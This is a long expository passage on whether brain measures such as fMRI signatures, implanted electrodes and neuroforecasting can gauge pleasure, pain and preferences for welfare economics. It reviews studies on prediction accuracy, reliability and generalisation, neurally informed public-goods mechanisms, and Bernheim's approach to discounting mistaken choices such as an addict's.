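Brain activity during pleasure and pain is also similar in many ways, which makes it hard to tell which of the two someone is feeling. In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave the same 58 people liquid chocolate in one scan and capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, in another. The volunteers rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt throughout each 14.5-minute scan. The researchers trained one model to predict the strength of the feeling, whether good or bad, and another to predict where it fell on a scale from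 unpleasant to pleasant. Predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.25 for strength but only 0.11 for position on the scale. In a new group of 62 people, the correlation for strength fell to 0.16. Both models still did better than chance.

*Investigating the Predictive Value of Functional MRI to Appetitive and Aversive Stimuli* (McCabe and Rocha-Rego, 2016) found a similar weakness in a simpler test with 25 people. Its model used brain scans to distinguish the taste of chocolate from a tasteless rinse with 86.5 per cent accuracy, but from an unpleasant strawberry medicine with only 73 per cent. For a picture of chocolate, accuracy was 88.5 per cent against a plain grey image and 63.5 per cent against a picture of mouldy strawberries, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model could have distinguished chocolate from the grey image by detecting that people were looking at an object,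 rather than that they felt pleasure.

These methods are better at detecting that a feeling is strong than at telling whether it is pleasant or painful, which is a serious weakness for judging welfare.

### Why high accuracy and a low correlation can go together

A brain signature that can be used to identify the more painful of two experiences 80 per cent of the time may still explain only a quarter of the variation in pain. Two-way tests usually compare only extreme cases. They also depend only on which score is higher, so an error counts only if it reverses the order. If researchers average several trials before comparing, much of the random error cancels out.

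Suppose someone draws one trial from the top 30 per cent by rating and one from the bottom 30 per cent, and guesses that the trial with the higher brain score has the higher rating. If ratings and errors both follow a bell curve, the correlation between brain scores and ratings across trials determines how often the guess is right.

| Correlation with ratings | Variation explained | Correct, one trial from each end | Correct, average of four from each end |
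|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1% | 57% | 64% |
| 0.28 | 8% | 68% | 83% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 82% | 97% |
| 0.66 | 44% | 91% | over 99% |

Woo and colleagues report real figures close to those in the third row. Across six studies, the pain signature combined with a second one they developed explained 22 to 30 per cent of the trial-to-trial variation in pain. The two signatures distinguished the most painful 30 per cent of trials from the least painful 30 per cent with about 80 per cent accuracy for single trials, and over 94 per cent for averages of four or more.

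Whether that is good enough depends on the use. An economist who wants to know which of two noise levels bothers a group of residents more could average many readings. An engineer who wants to know whether a user enjoyed one particular song has only one reading, and the user's reaction may not be extreme.

### When the feeling changes and the stimulus does not

Most signatures predict ratings well partly because the experimenter varies the stimulus. If people rate hotter probes as more painful, a measure of heat reaching the brain will predict their ratings, even if it misses everything else that affects pain. A tougher test is to predict how ratings differ when the stimulus stays the same.

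The Neurologic Pain Signature explains little of the considerable variation in people's pain ratings at the same temperature. It also fails to explain the pain relief people report from a placebo, from reframing the pain, or from a sense of control over it. Woo and colleagues built their second signature to account for what the first does not. Using scans of 137 people, they removed from the pain ratings whatever the temperature and the first signature could account for, then trained a model on the remainder. In 46 new people, each signature accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in single-trial pain that the other did not explain.

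They also used data from 17 people who had learned that one sound signalled high pain and another low pain. When the same medium heat followed both sounds, participants rated it 5.08 on average after the high-pain sound and 3.42 after the low-pain sound. Responses in the new signature helped explain this shift statistically, but those in the older one did not.

Expectation may have changed how much the heat hurt, in which case the older signature is incomplete. Or it may have changed what people thought they should report, in which case the new signature may partly reflect the act of judging. Because the new signature was derived from the ratings, its agreement with them doesn't show which explanation is right.

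The same problem arises with pleasure. In 2008, Hilke Plassmann and her colleagues gave 20 people in a brain scanner sips of Cabernet Sauvignon and told them a price for each. They served some wines twice at different prices, such as a 5-dollar wine once at its real price and once at 45 dollars. People rated the same wine as more pleasant when they thought it was expensive, and activity rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, close to the region that Berridge and Kringelbach consider a good candidate for tracking pleasure. Activity did not rise in the areas that first process taste. When the volunteers later tasted the wines without prices, the difference in ratings disappeared.

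The natural interpretation is that the price made the wine more enjoyable and the brain measure accurately reflected this. The brain activity is some evidence that the drinkers weren't just being polite about an expensive bottle. But activity in this region also tracks how much people value things they have not yet consumed, so it might reflect a belief that the wine is good as well as enjoyment of it.

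*The expectations humans have of a pleasurable sensation asymmetrically shape neuronal responses* (Luo, Lohrenz and colleagues, 2024) describes a hot sauce experiment in which ratings and brain signatures diverged. The researchers squirted water, mild sauce or hot sauce into volunteers' mouths during brain scans. In one run, grey chilli peppers appeared on a screen before each squirt and gave no clue to its strength. In the next, the peppers' colour showed how hot the squirt would be. The researchers analysed data from 24 people who liked the burn and 22 who disliked it.

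Among people who disliked the burn, the informative cues lowered liking ratings for both sauces. The Neurologic Pain Signature also responded more to sauce than to water, but only when the cues were informative. Among people who liked the burn, a published pleasure signature changed with the cues, but liking ratings did not change significantly. Judged by the ratings, the signature gave a false reading. Evidence other than the ratings would be needed to show that it detected pleasure the ratings missed.

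The evidence is too weak to choose between these explanations. The three-way test for a difference between the two groups was not significant for ratings of either heat or liking, and Luo and colleagues warn against interpreting the results as a group difference. The informative cues also always came in the second run, so practice or a mouth already sore from capsaicin may have affected the results.

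Reports can also change without a visible change in the scan. In *Pain modulation by intranasal oxytocin and emotional picture viewing*, the hormone oxytocin strengthened the effect of emotional pictures on how unpleasant people said painful heat was, but the researchers found no corresponding effect on brain activity related to pain intensity. Such an effect may have been too small to detect.

A brain measure would be most useful for people who cannot report what they feel, such as newborns, patients under anaesthetic and some patients with severe brain injuries, but nobody can check it against ratings in these groups. The signatures come from volunteers who were awake and able to use a rating scale, and an injured or immature brain may be organised differently. A high pain score in an unresponsive patient could mean that she is in pain. It could also mean that signals from the injury reach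 her brain without her feeling anything, since the signature was built largely on responses to painful stimuli. If her score, heart rate and grimacing all fell after a painkiller, the case for pain would be stronger, but each of these can also change without conscious feeling. A doctor could reasonably treat a high score as a reason to give pain relief without treating a low score as a reason to withhold it.

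### Inferring a feeling from a brain region

Many claims about pleasure in the brain rely on reverse inference, in which a researcher sees activity in a region that was active during pleasure in other studies and concludes that the person is feeling pleasure. Russell Poldrack analysed this kind of argument in a 2006 article. Reverse inference works only to the extent that the region is active during pleasure and inactive otherwise.

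His example was Broca's area, a region that textbooks associate with language. In a large database, it was active in about 19 per cent of comparisons that involved language and 8 per cent of those that did not. If a comparison is equally likely to involve language or not, activity there raises the probability that it does from 50 per cent to only 69 per cent.

Regions that researchers associate with emotion do no better. Chang and colleagues found that average activity in the amygdala, the insula or the anterior cingulate distinguished the most disturbing pictures from the least disturbing only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 93.5 per cent for the signature. Willems and colleagues found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to pleasure, fell when people felt more relief. Lee and colleagues report that a part of the insula well known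 for its role in pain did not predict their volunteers' pain.

Signatures are less prone to this mistake because they use the pattern across many regions and researchers test them against other states. But researchers can only show that a signature is specific relative to the states they have tested. The reward signature looked specific until researchers tested it on people looking at faces. Nobody has tested the pleasure signature against the full range of everyday feelings, such as curiosity, pride and relief.

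### Repeating the measurement

A useful measure should produce similar results when repeated on the same person. Researchers usually summarise this with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same score and 0 if the scores are all noise. In 2020, Maxwell Elliott and his colleagues combined 90 experiments, with 1,008 participants in total, and found an average of 0.40 for common fMRI tasks, which is too low to compare individuals with much confidence.

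Low reliability in these tasks may partly reflect that most of them measured average activity in single regions. The Neurologic Pain Signature instead combines activity across many regions. Xiaochun Han and colleagues reported in 2022 that its test-retest reliability was 0.84 within a day, with about 70 trials per person, and 0.46 over a month, with only five trials per person. More trials improve reliability, but they also mean more time in the scanner and more pain.

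A measure can also track changes within one person without ranking different people well. In the same work, the signature predicted changes in a person's own pain much better than it predicted which people reported more pain than others. That would be enough to find out which of two treatments hurts a patient less, but not to calculate Edgeworth's sum of happiness, which needs a unit that is the same for everyone.

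### Choices made during analysis

Brain scans go through many processing steps before they produce a result, and researchers can reasonably do each step in several ways. In a study published in 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making gambles and the same nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On a typical hypothesis, about a fifth of the teams reached a different conclusion from the majority.

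Researchers who study reward must also choose a comparison, because brain activity during a reward is only meaningful relative to activity at another time. Two researchers who use different comparisons could both report "reward activity" but measure different things. Demidenko, Weigard and colleagues (2021), in *Interactions between methodological and interindividual variability*, examined how different comparisons within one standard money task change the brain maps and their links with behaviour.

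A published signature removes some of this freedom, because its weights are fixed before the new scans exist. But researchers still have to clean and align the scans, and may lose many of them. Kryklywy, Ehlers and colleagues (2023, *Decomposing Neural Representational Patterns of Discriminatory and Hedonic Information during Somatosensory Stimulation*) scanned 121 people while they felt a gentle brush on the arm or an unpleasant pressure on the thumb. They found that the brain represents the pleasant and unpleasant qualities of touch separately from touch itself. But this result comes from only 67 of the participants. Most of the others were excluded because processing failed or files were missing, and only two because they had moved too much. All had also shown in an earlier session that they reacted reliably to the brush and the pressure.

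### From one person or pleasure to another

Accuracy often falls when researchers apply a signature in a new setting. The preprint of *A multivariate brain signature for reward* reports 92 per cent accuracy on another version of the money task with 12 people, but 73 per cent on a gambling task with 1,084. Both tasks involve winning and losing money, so accuracy might fall further for pleasures such as friendship or music.

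Brain responses may also differ between people. In *Pattern recognition reveals sex‐dependent neural substrates of sexual perception*, researchers showed sexual films and pictures to 46 men and 45 women. They could predict a viewer's sex from the brain response, even when they trained a model on one experiment and tested it on the other. A signature of sexual pleasure trained on men might therefore measure women's pleasure inaccurately.

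Some evidence suggests that brain signatures do transfer to new people and new stimuli. The picture signature worked about equally well whatever the person's age, sex, ethnicity or IQ, although 86 per cent of the test sample was white. It also predicted a person's ratings better than a signature trained on that person's own scans, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.54 respectively. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to personal signatures having too little training data and picking up too much noise. For pleasure, the best evidence of transfer is that Kragel and colleagues' signature responded to tastes and cartoons without having been trained on either, although only 37 people were tested.

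### Electrodes inside the brain

Electrodes inside the skull avoid some of the limits of fMRI. They record electrical activity directly and can reach deep regions, and some devices work while the patient is at home. But they require surgery, so the evidence comes from small groups of patients who had a medical reason for them.

In 2018, Omid Sani, Maryam Shanechi and colleagues predicted changes in mood from the brain activity of seven people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. The patients answered questions about their mood over several days in hospital, and the researchers trained a model for each patient. The models used activity at a small number of sites, mostly in regions associated with emotion.

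In a 2023 study, Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues implanted electrodes in the anterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex of four people with chronic pain, three after a stroke and one in a missing limb. For months, the patients rated their pain several times a day and recorded their brain activity at the same time. The recordings predicted whether a patient's pain was high or low, and those from the orbitofrontal cortex were more informative. The patterns tended to differ from those during brief painful heat, so a brain signature of laboratory pain may not also measure chronic pain.

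Such recordings come closer to Edgeworth's continuous curve than any scanner does, at least for one patient at a time. But both teams fitted each model to a single patient's ratings, so comparing readings between patients would not show who felt worse.

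## Predicting choices that cannot be observed

Researchers fit neural signatures to people's ratings of how they feel. They can fit the same kind of model to people's choices, then use brain responses to predict choices that nobody can observe. This could help with one of the two gaps Bernheim describes, the lack of choice data for goods such as a clean coastline, which consumers never get to choose. Choice would remain the standard of welfare, and brain scans would only help economists estimate what people would choose.

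*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) calls this approach non-choice revealed preference. An analyst records people's reactions to some options while they are not choosing between them, then lets the same people choose and estimates how their reactions relate to their choices. She then records their reactions to an option that nobody can really offer, and uses the estimated relation to predict what they would choose if it were available. The reactions could be brain activity, changes in pupil size or answers to hypothetical questions. A contingent valuation survey also counts, if the analyst corrects the answers for people's tendency to overstate what they would pay.

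A model of choice can use signals that a measure of pleasure should exclude. Suppose an area of visual cortex is more active when someone looks at a snack she will later pick, because she looks at it more closely. That activity isn't pleasure, but it helps to predict her choice. Smith and colleagues used the whole brain partly for this reason, and their accuracy fell when they used only the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two regions often linked to value. Signals of wanting rather than liking can also help to predict a choice, but the prediction is then no better as evidence of welfare than the choice itself.

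### A hundred snacks and fifty surprise choices

Smith and colleagues scanned 35 people at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and excluded eight who moved their heads too much, leaving 27. The participants had not eaten for at least four hours. In the scanner they looked at pictures of 100 snacks, each shown three times for 2.75 seconds. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the foods at the end, but not that they would have to choose between foods. After the scan, the researchers asked them to pick their favourite from each of a series of pairs. There was an even chance that they would have to eat their pick from one of those pairs.

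The choices had to be a surprise, because people who expect to choose may start choosing in the scanner. *Choice from Non-Choice* (Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2011), an earlier study, was less strict about this. Its participants first decided whether to play lotteries, so that the researchers could locate the areas each person's brain used for valuation. The participants then looked at DVDs, CDs, stationery and lotteries, and later chose between every possible pair of items. Activity in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex during viewing predicted these choices. But every few viewing trials, participants were asked to decide whether to buy one of the items, and Smith and colleagues suspect that this could have made participants treat the other trials as purchases too.

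Smith and colleagues also wanted to predict choices between items that their model had never encountered. Their first ten participants each chose between 200 pairs drawn from the 100 snacks, so the same snack could appear in several pairs. The model seemed to predict well over 80 per cent of the choices correctly, which the researchers thought was too good to be true. A brain map has about 45,000 voxels, and by chance one of them may respond to crisps and to no other snack. Suppose a person picks crisps over raisins and raisins over crackers. The model can give a high weight to the "crisps" voxel and a low weight to the "crackers" voxel, and correctly predict that she will pick crisps over crackers. The ranking comes entirely from her earlier choices, and the scan only identifies the snack. Such a model would be useless for an oil spill, because there are no earlier choices to learn from.

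The other 17 people therefore chose between 50 pairs in which no snack appeared twice. For each pair, the researchers took the brain's response to one snack and subtracted its response to the other, voxel by voxel. They then estimated the probability that the person would choose the first snack:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = c + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here d is the difference in response at a voxel, w is that voxel's weight and c is a constant. If s is zero, the probability is 50 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as s increases. Like Chang and colleagues, the researchers chose the weights with the lasso and tested each model by cross-validation. They left out two of the 50 pairs at a time.

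The models predicted 61.3 per cent of the choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 44 to 76 per cent. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) predicted choices between food packages from brain activity with similar accuracy, at most 61.2 per cent.

### Calibration and resolution

To estimate demand, an economist needs to know how likely a person is to pick an option, such as whether the chance is 60 or 90 per cent. Smith and colleagues therefore judged their forecasts by two standards. Forecasts are well calibrated if events with a predicted probability of 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. They have high resolution if the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 100 per cent. A forecaster who gives every snack a 50 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated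 but has no resolution, so her forecasts are useless. Being certain every time would give her the highest possible resolution, but she would probably be badly calibrated.

The table compares each forecast's expected accuracy, based on the model's own probabilities, with its actual accuracy. The first three rows cover individual choices, and the last two cover whether a group, on average, rated a snack above or below the middle-ranked snack.

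| Forecast | Expected correct | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 people | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| The nine people whose models beat guessing | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| The other eight | 72.6% | 53.5% |
| Average ratings, same group | 79% | 73% |
| Average ratings, new group | 79.7% | 60.3% |

The models had the same resolution for both groups of people, but were reasonably well calibrated only for the group of nine. For these nine, predictions with an average probability of 53.8 per cent were correct 56.7 per cent of the time, and those with an average probability of 92.7 per cent were correct 84.4 per cent of the time. On average, the success rate rose by about eight percentage points for every ten-point increase in predicted probability. For the other eight people, the success rate did not rise with the predicted probability.

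The gap between the two groups probably exaggerates how much people differ, because the researchers divided them by success rate. If all 17 people had been equally predictable, chance over 50 choices would still have produced a gap of about 11 points between the better and worse halves. The actual gap was about 15. The difference in calibration is harder to attribute to chance, since the researchers did not sort people by it.

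Even if the models work for some people and not for others, nobody yet knows how to tell these people apart beforehand. Smith and colleagues found no detectable link between the models' success and how quickly people responded to occasional questions in the scanner, how strong their preferences were or how much they moved their heads. The researchers could find out whose snack forecasts to trust by comparing them with later choices, but they would have no later choices to compare with forecasts about an oil spill.

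### Predicting the average of a group

Economists usually need to predict what a population would do, and errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. Smith and colleagues therefore averaged the brain responses of all 27 participants and tried to predict the group's average ratings of snacks that were not used to fit the model. The forecasts were correct 73 per cent of the time, close to the expected 79 per cent. The predicted ratings explained 20 per cent of the variation in the actual averages.

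The results were much weaker for new people. The researchers fitted a model to 14 participants and applied it to the other 13, repeating this with 200 random divisions of the group. A higher predicted probability still went with a higher success rate, but the forecasts were correct only 60.3 per cent of the time, rather than the expected 79.7 per cent. An economist could avoid this problem by scanning each new group and fitting a new model to its choices, but would lose the convenience of a single formula for everyone.

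These group forecasts are also less direct, because they predict ratings rather than choices. Each participant had received different pairs, so the researchers could not calculate what share of the group preferred one snack to another. They used the ratings participants had given on a seven-point scale after making their choices. Smith and colleagues justify this by noting that the ratings agreed closely with the choices. People had picked the snack they later rated higher about 85 per cent of the time in one version of the experiment and 90 per cent in the other.

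Given that agreement, the scan may have been unnecessary, since a rating takes a few seconds and costs almost nothing. The comparison somewhat favours the ratings, because people may have adjusted them to fit the choices they had just made. But ratings collected before the choices would have to be far less accurate than these for a scan that is correct 61 per cent of the time to outperform them.

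A scan could still be useful if it corrected errors in what people say. Smith and colleagues left for later work whether brain data improved on people's reports. They cite two 2011 studies in which brain responses to anti-smoking messages predicted whether smokers would quit or cut down, and in one the brain data improved on the smokers' own reports. Snacks are a poor test of this advantage because few people have a reason to misreport whether they like crisps. People have more reason to misreport when they are deciding whether to give up a habit, support a good cause or pay a tax.

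### Using a scan to encourage honest answers

People have a reason to misreport how much they value a public good, such as a cleaner environment or a security guard for a block of flats, when they must share its cost. Everyone in the block benefits from the guard, whoever pays, so if a resident's share depends on how much she says she values the guard, she can save money by understating that value and hoping that her neighbours will pay. If enough residents do the same, they will not hire a guard even when their combined benefit would exceed the cost.

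Economists have looked for rules that would prevent this free-riding. Under ideal rules, the group would provide the good exactly when its total benefit exceeds its cost, each member would do best by answering honestly whatever the others did, the members would cover the whole cost themselves, and nobody would expect to lose by taking part. In 1977, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that no rules based only on what people report can satisfy all four conditions.

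In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009) got around this result by adding a second source of information. In each round of their experiment, a participant in an fMRI scanner learned how much an imaginary public good was worth to her, which was either a low amount (0 to 2 dollars) or a high one (8 to 10 dollars). The good cost 5 dollars for each member of her group. She then reported whether her value was high or low, and the group received the good if the reported values added up to more than the cost. The researchers used a classifier, a program that sorts brain scans into categories, to predict from her brain's response to the amount whether it was high or low. If her report did not match this prediction, she paid a higher tax.

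A simplified version shows why an unreliable classifier can be enough. Suppose everyone whose report disagrees with the classifier pays a fixed fine, F, and the classifier is correct with probability p. An honest person pays the fine only when the classifier is wrong, which has probability 1 − p. A liar pays it when the classifier is right, which has probability p. Lying therefore increases her expected fine by:

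pF − (1 − p)F = (2p − 1)F

If the classifier is right 60 per cent of the time, lying costs an extra fifth of the fine on average. A large enough fine would outweigh any gain from lying. But honest people would also pay it 40 per cent of the time, which could put off anyone who dislikes risk. The taxes in the experiment were more complicated but had a similar effect. Telling the truth was the best choice for people with low values if the classifier was at all better than chance, and for people with high values if its accuracy was above 55 per cent.

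The researchers told the ten participants that the classifier had been 60 per cent accurate in an earlier experiment. The participants were honest almost all the time, overstating low values in 3.5 per cent of cases and understating high ones in 0.5 per cent. The group achieved 93 per cent of the benefit it could have had if everyone's values had been public knowledge. The researchers calculated that the best rules that met the other three conditions without brain data would have achieved 23 per cent.

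The classifier was correct only 56 per cent of the time, with a standard error of four points, so it may have been no better than guessing. Participants did not learn its accuracy during the experiment, and when asked afterwards, they guessed 64 per cent. Their honesty depended on this belief. If repeated use showed people that the classifier was hardly better than chance, they would have less reason to stay honest. Fewer people might also take part, because the system ensured an expected gain for everyone only if accuracy was above about 60 per cent.

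The scan was useful in this experiment because it gave people a reason to answer truthfully, but the information about value still came from their answers. Krajbich and colleagues note that any signal known to carry some information about value would work, perhaps even pupil size. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a scan can detect how much someone values a real public good. The researchers assigned the values and displayed them as dollar amounts, so the classifier only had to distinguish responses to small and large sums.

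*Exploring the scope of neurometrically informed mechanism design* (Krajbich, Camerer and Rangel, 2017) reports two more experiments under more realistic conditions. The approach still worked with a larger range of values, and even though most participants were averse to risk and losses.

In Caltech's announcement of the 2009 experiment, Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, imagined that instead of holding a vote on whether to fund a new highway, a government could scan a random sample of the people who would benefit to find out whether it was worth the money. The scan would have to measure how much those people value the highway itself, which is much harder than checking whether a person has reported a number honestly.

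### Forecasting markets from a few dozen people

Other researchers use brain scans to predict what large numbers of other people will do. In an early fMRI study, activity in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex correlated with the popularity of songs over the three years after the scans. Researchers have since applied this method, which they call neuroforecasting, to advertisements, microloans and online videos. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* (2023) extends it to the customers of a restaurant chain. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (2021) extends it to share prices, and notes that brain activity sometimes forecasts collective choices better than the stated preferences or choices of the people scanned.

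It seems odd that a person's brain activity could predict what strangers will choose better than her own choices do. *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), a study of crowdfunding, suggests an explanation. People may share a quick emotional reaction to an option, but then weigh it against considerations such as risk and delay in their own ways. Their final choices reflect both, so the choices of a small group may be a poor guide to everyone else's. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, express this idea as an equation:

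U = Vₐ + Vᵢ

Here U is an option's utility to one person, Vₐ is the part she shares with other people, and Vᵢ is the part specific to her. If activity in the nucleus accumbens mainly reflects Vₐ, measuring it in a few dozen people might predict a market's behavior better than those people's own choices do.

To test this, Genevsky and colleagues used existing scans of 37 people who had decided whether to fund crowdfunding projects and 40 who had decided whether to watch videos. They then collected new choices online from 2,956 people about the same projects and from 992 about the same videos. They used activity in the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex to explain how popular each item was with the online groups. To find out whether similarity between the scanned and online groups mattered, they separately analyzed the quarter of online participants most similar to the scanned group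 in age, sex and other characteristics, and the quarter least similar.

The table shows how much of the variation in popularity each kind of evidence explained.

| Online group | Choices of scanned people | Their brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding, everyone | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Crowdfunding, most similar quarter | 19% | 21% | 36% |
| Crowdfunding, least similar quarter | 8% | 23% | 27% |
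| Videos, everyone | 0.5% | 22% | 23% |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.4% | 19% | 19% |
| Videos, least similar quarter | 4% | 23% | 27% |

Brain activity explained popularity better than the scanned people's choices did in every row, though only slightly better in the second. That row is also the only one in which their choices were a statistically significant predictor of popularity. Accumbens activity was a significant predictor in all six rows, while medial prefrontal activity was not significant in any. Accumbens responses also varied less from person to person than medial prefrontal responses did, which fits the theory that the accumbens reflects a shared reaction.

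This study is better evidence than the snack experiment that a scan can add information, because the researchers compared brain activity directly with the same people's choices. But they scanned only about 40 people, and for the same price an analyst could survey a much larger and more representative group. The online market in this study was such a group, and an analyst who could recruit 2,956 people to say which projects they would fund would not need to predict their answers from brain scans.

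The forecasts are also an easier test than those of Smith and colleagues, who predicted choices about snacks they had not used to fit their models. Genevsky and colleagues fitted their equations to the same projects and videos whose popularity they were explaining, so their percentages do not show how accurate the equations would be for new ones. The online choices also correlated only weakly with real market outcomes, at 0.12 for the results of the original crowdfunding campaigns and 0.24 for the real popularity of the videos, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

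Genevsky and colleagues estimate that scans of 20 to 25 people are enough for a forecast. They based this estimate on smaller samples drawn repeatedly from a group whose brain activity they had already found to be related to popularity. A new group of 25 might not show the same relation.

### From snacks to an oil spill

The obvious objection to valuing a clean coastline with this method is that nobody could check the result, because people will never make a real choice about an oil spill.

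Smith and colleagues consider this objection misguided. They argue that economists routinely estimate policy effects that they cannot observe directly, and that whether anyone can check a prediction depends on what is being predicted, not on the method used. If a relation between brain responses and choices held across many kinds of goods, including some related to the environment, and passed many tests, economists could reasonably trust it where it could not be tested.

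This is a good answer to the claim that the method could never work, but it sets a standard that a model fitted to snacks does not meet. Smith and colleagues tested only snacks, on people who had not eaten for hours, and the predicted probabilities were unreliable even when they applied the model to other people looking at the same kind of picture. Some of the voxels that predict a choice between snacks may respond to sweetness or hunger, which have little to do with how people value a coastline.

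The answer would also have to be an amount of money. The snack model predicts which of two similar things a person will take, but a government deciding how much to spend on safer tankers needs to know how much people would pay to prevent a spill. To estimate that, researchers would have to train the model on choices with real prices, over a range wide enough to include what people might plausibly pay to protect a coastline.

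The success of accumbens activity in market forecasts may not carry over either. A quick emotional reaction may largely determine whether someone watches a video, but how much she would pay to protect a distant coastline may depend more on what she thinks about wildlife, future generations and her household budget. A photograph of an oil-covered seabird would probably provoke a strong brain response, but that response might be much the same whether the spill killed a hundred birds or a hundred thousand.

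Smith and colleagues have some reason to think that the brain evaluates things even when people aren't making a real choice. They cite a 2009 study by Maël Lebreton and colleagues, in which people judged the age of paintings, faces and houses. Activity in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex was related to how much they liked each one, although nobody asked them about that during the task. In a 2011 study by Min Jeong Kang and colleagues, activity in the same regions was related to value in both real and hypothetical choices. This makes it more plausible that a model trained on real choices could predict hypothetical ones. But if the brain responds similarly to both, a scan may not reveal when a person's hypothetical answer is too generous.

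Economists could test the method on environmental goods that they can offer, such as a donation that protects a stretch of beach. They could train one model on brain responses and another on survey answers to predict choices about other goods, then compare how well each predicts what people give. A third model that used both would show whether brain scans improve on predictions from survey answers already corrected for exaggeration.

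## Using brain evidence to set mistaken choices aside

Bernheim thinks brain evidence could also help with the other gap in the evidence from choices, which is that a person's choices can conflict. Economists would use the brain evidence to find out which of the conflicting choices rest on faulty information, and would judge the person's welfare from the others.

### Ranking options when choices conflict

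Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, write their rule for conflicting choices as a relation, P*:

x P* y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is also available.

The word "never" applies only to the choices the analyst has decided to count. Bernheim presents the approach as defining welfare by choice itself, rather than by well-being or the goals behind the choice.

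This ranking cannot go in circles. Suppose x ranks above y, and y above z. When all three are available, the person cannot pick y, because x is available, or z, because y is. She must pick x even though z is available, so z cannot rank above x. But she might still pick z when x and z are the only options, and then neither ranks above the other.

Bernheim applies the rule to a recovering alcoholic who drinks whenever he socialises with drinkers, but who at other times would happily make a binding commitment not to. Suppose he would sign the commitment on Monday morning, but drinks in a bar on Friday if he has not signed it. Both choices are about whether he drinks among drinkers on Friday. He chooses to drink in one case and not to in the other, so P* ranks neither option above the other. P* therefore gives no guidance to a government deciding whether to help him bind himself.

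### Why a misinformed choice should not guide a planner

Bernheim's argument for setting some choices aside starts from ordinary economic practice. He imagines a planner who must pick A or B for someone and who knows a fact that affects which is better. The person has sometimes chosen A and sometimes B. The planner learns that whenever the person chose B, he had no access to the fact, or someone had misinformed him about it. Economists would already tell the planner to follow the choice of A, because they respect people's choices only when those choices are informed.

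Second, it doesn't matter why the person was misinformed. He may have overlooked the fact, forgotten it, or misunderstood it. In each case, he chose B without taking the fact into account, so a planner who knows the fact should not copy his choice.

Finally, research on attention, memory, forecasting and learning can show when people lose or distort information in this way. Bernheim gives the example of someone who chooses A when he hears the options described aloud, but B when part of the description is in writing. If a brain scan showed damage to the circuits that process vision, the planner would have good reason to follow his choice of A.

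The first step is hard to dispute. The second is reasonable in the planner's case, because the person chose A every time he had the fact. Without those informed choices, evidence that he was inattentive would not show what he would have chosen if he had paid attention. People overlook something in almost every decision, and most of what they overlook would not have changed their choice.

Some mistakes are obvious without a brain scan. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) mentions American visitors to London who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Nobody concludes that they want to be hit by a truck, because they are trying to cross safely and would thank anyone who pulled them back. The drinker's case is different because his aim is in dispute.

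### How a drug could distort the forecast of reward

The 2005 article explains in words a mathematical model from Bernheim and Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). In the model, a person is always in one of two modes. In the "cold" mode, he chooses what he most prefers, which may include the drug. In the "hot" mode, he takes the drug regardless of what he prefers. Past use and cues such as the company of other users make the hot mode more likely. He knows this and can reduce the risk by staying at home or entering a rehabilitation clinic.

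Bernheim and Rangel use the brain evidence to justify treating drug use in the hot mode as a mistake. They argue that the dopamine system provides a fast, simple forecast of near-term pleasure, which it learns from prediction errors that normally shrink with experience. Addictive drugs cause dopamine release directly, which produces a prediction error even when the drug was no better than expected. The forecast therefore rises with each dose.

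Bernheim bases the claim that this process never settles on a model David Redish published in 2004, in which the drug keeps the error from falling below a certain size. Suppose a reward is always worth 1, the learner corrects half of each error, and the drug adds 0.4 to the error and never lets it fall below 0.4. The forecasts then change as follows.

| Number of experiences | Forecast for an ordinary reward | Forecast for the drug |
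|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 20.65 |

After 100 doses, the forecast is more than 20 times the actual reward. If the drug added 0.4 to the error each time but set no minimum error, the forecast would instead settle at 1.4, which is too high but stable.

A later experiment favours the milder version. When an animal has learned that a tone predicts food and a light is then added, the animal learns little about the light, because the food no longer comes as a surprise. Psychologists call this blocking. If cocaine always produced a surprise, blocking should not occur when the reward is cocaine. In 2007, Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler found that it still occurred in rats. This is evidence against a forecast that rises forever, though the forecast could still settle too high.

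Bernheim concludes that economists should not count the choices an addict makes when drug cues are present, because the forecast behind those choices is probably distorted. The table shows how excluding them changes the ranking for the drinker.

| Choices counted | What he chooses | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Sometimes drinking, sometimes not | None |
| Only those made away from cues | Not drinking | Not drinking is better |
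| Only those made in the bar | Drinking | Drinking is better |

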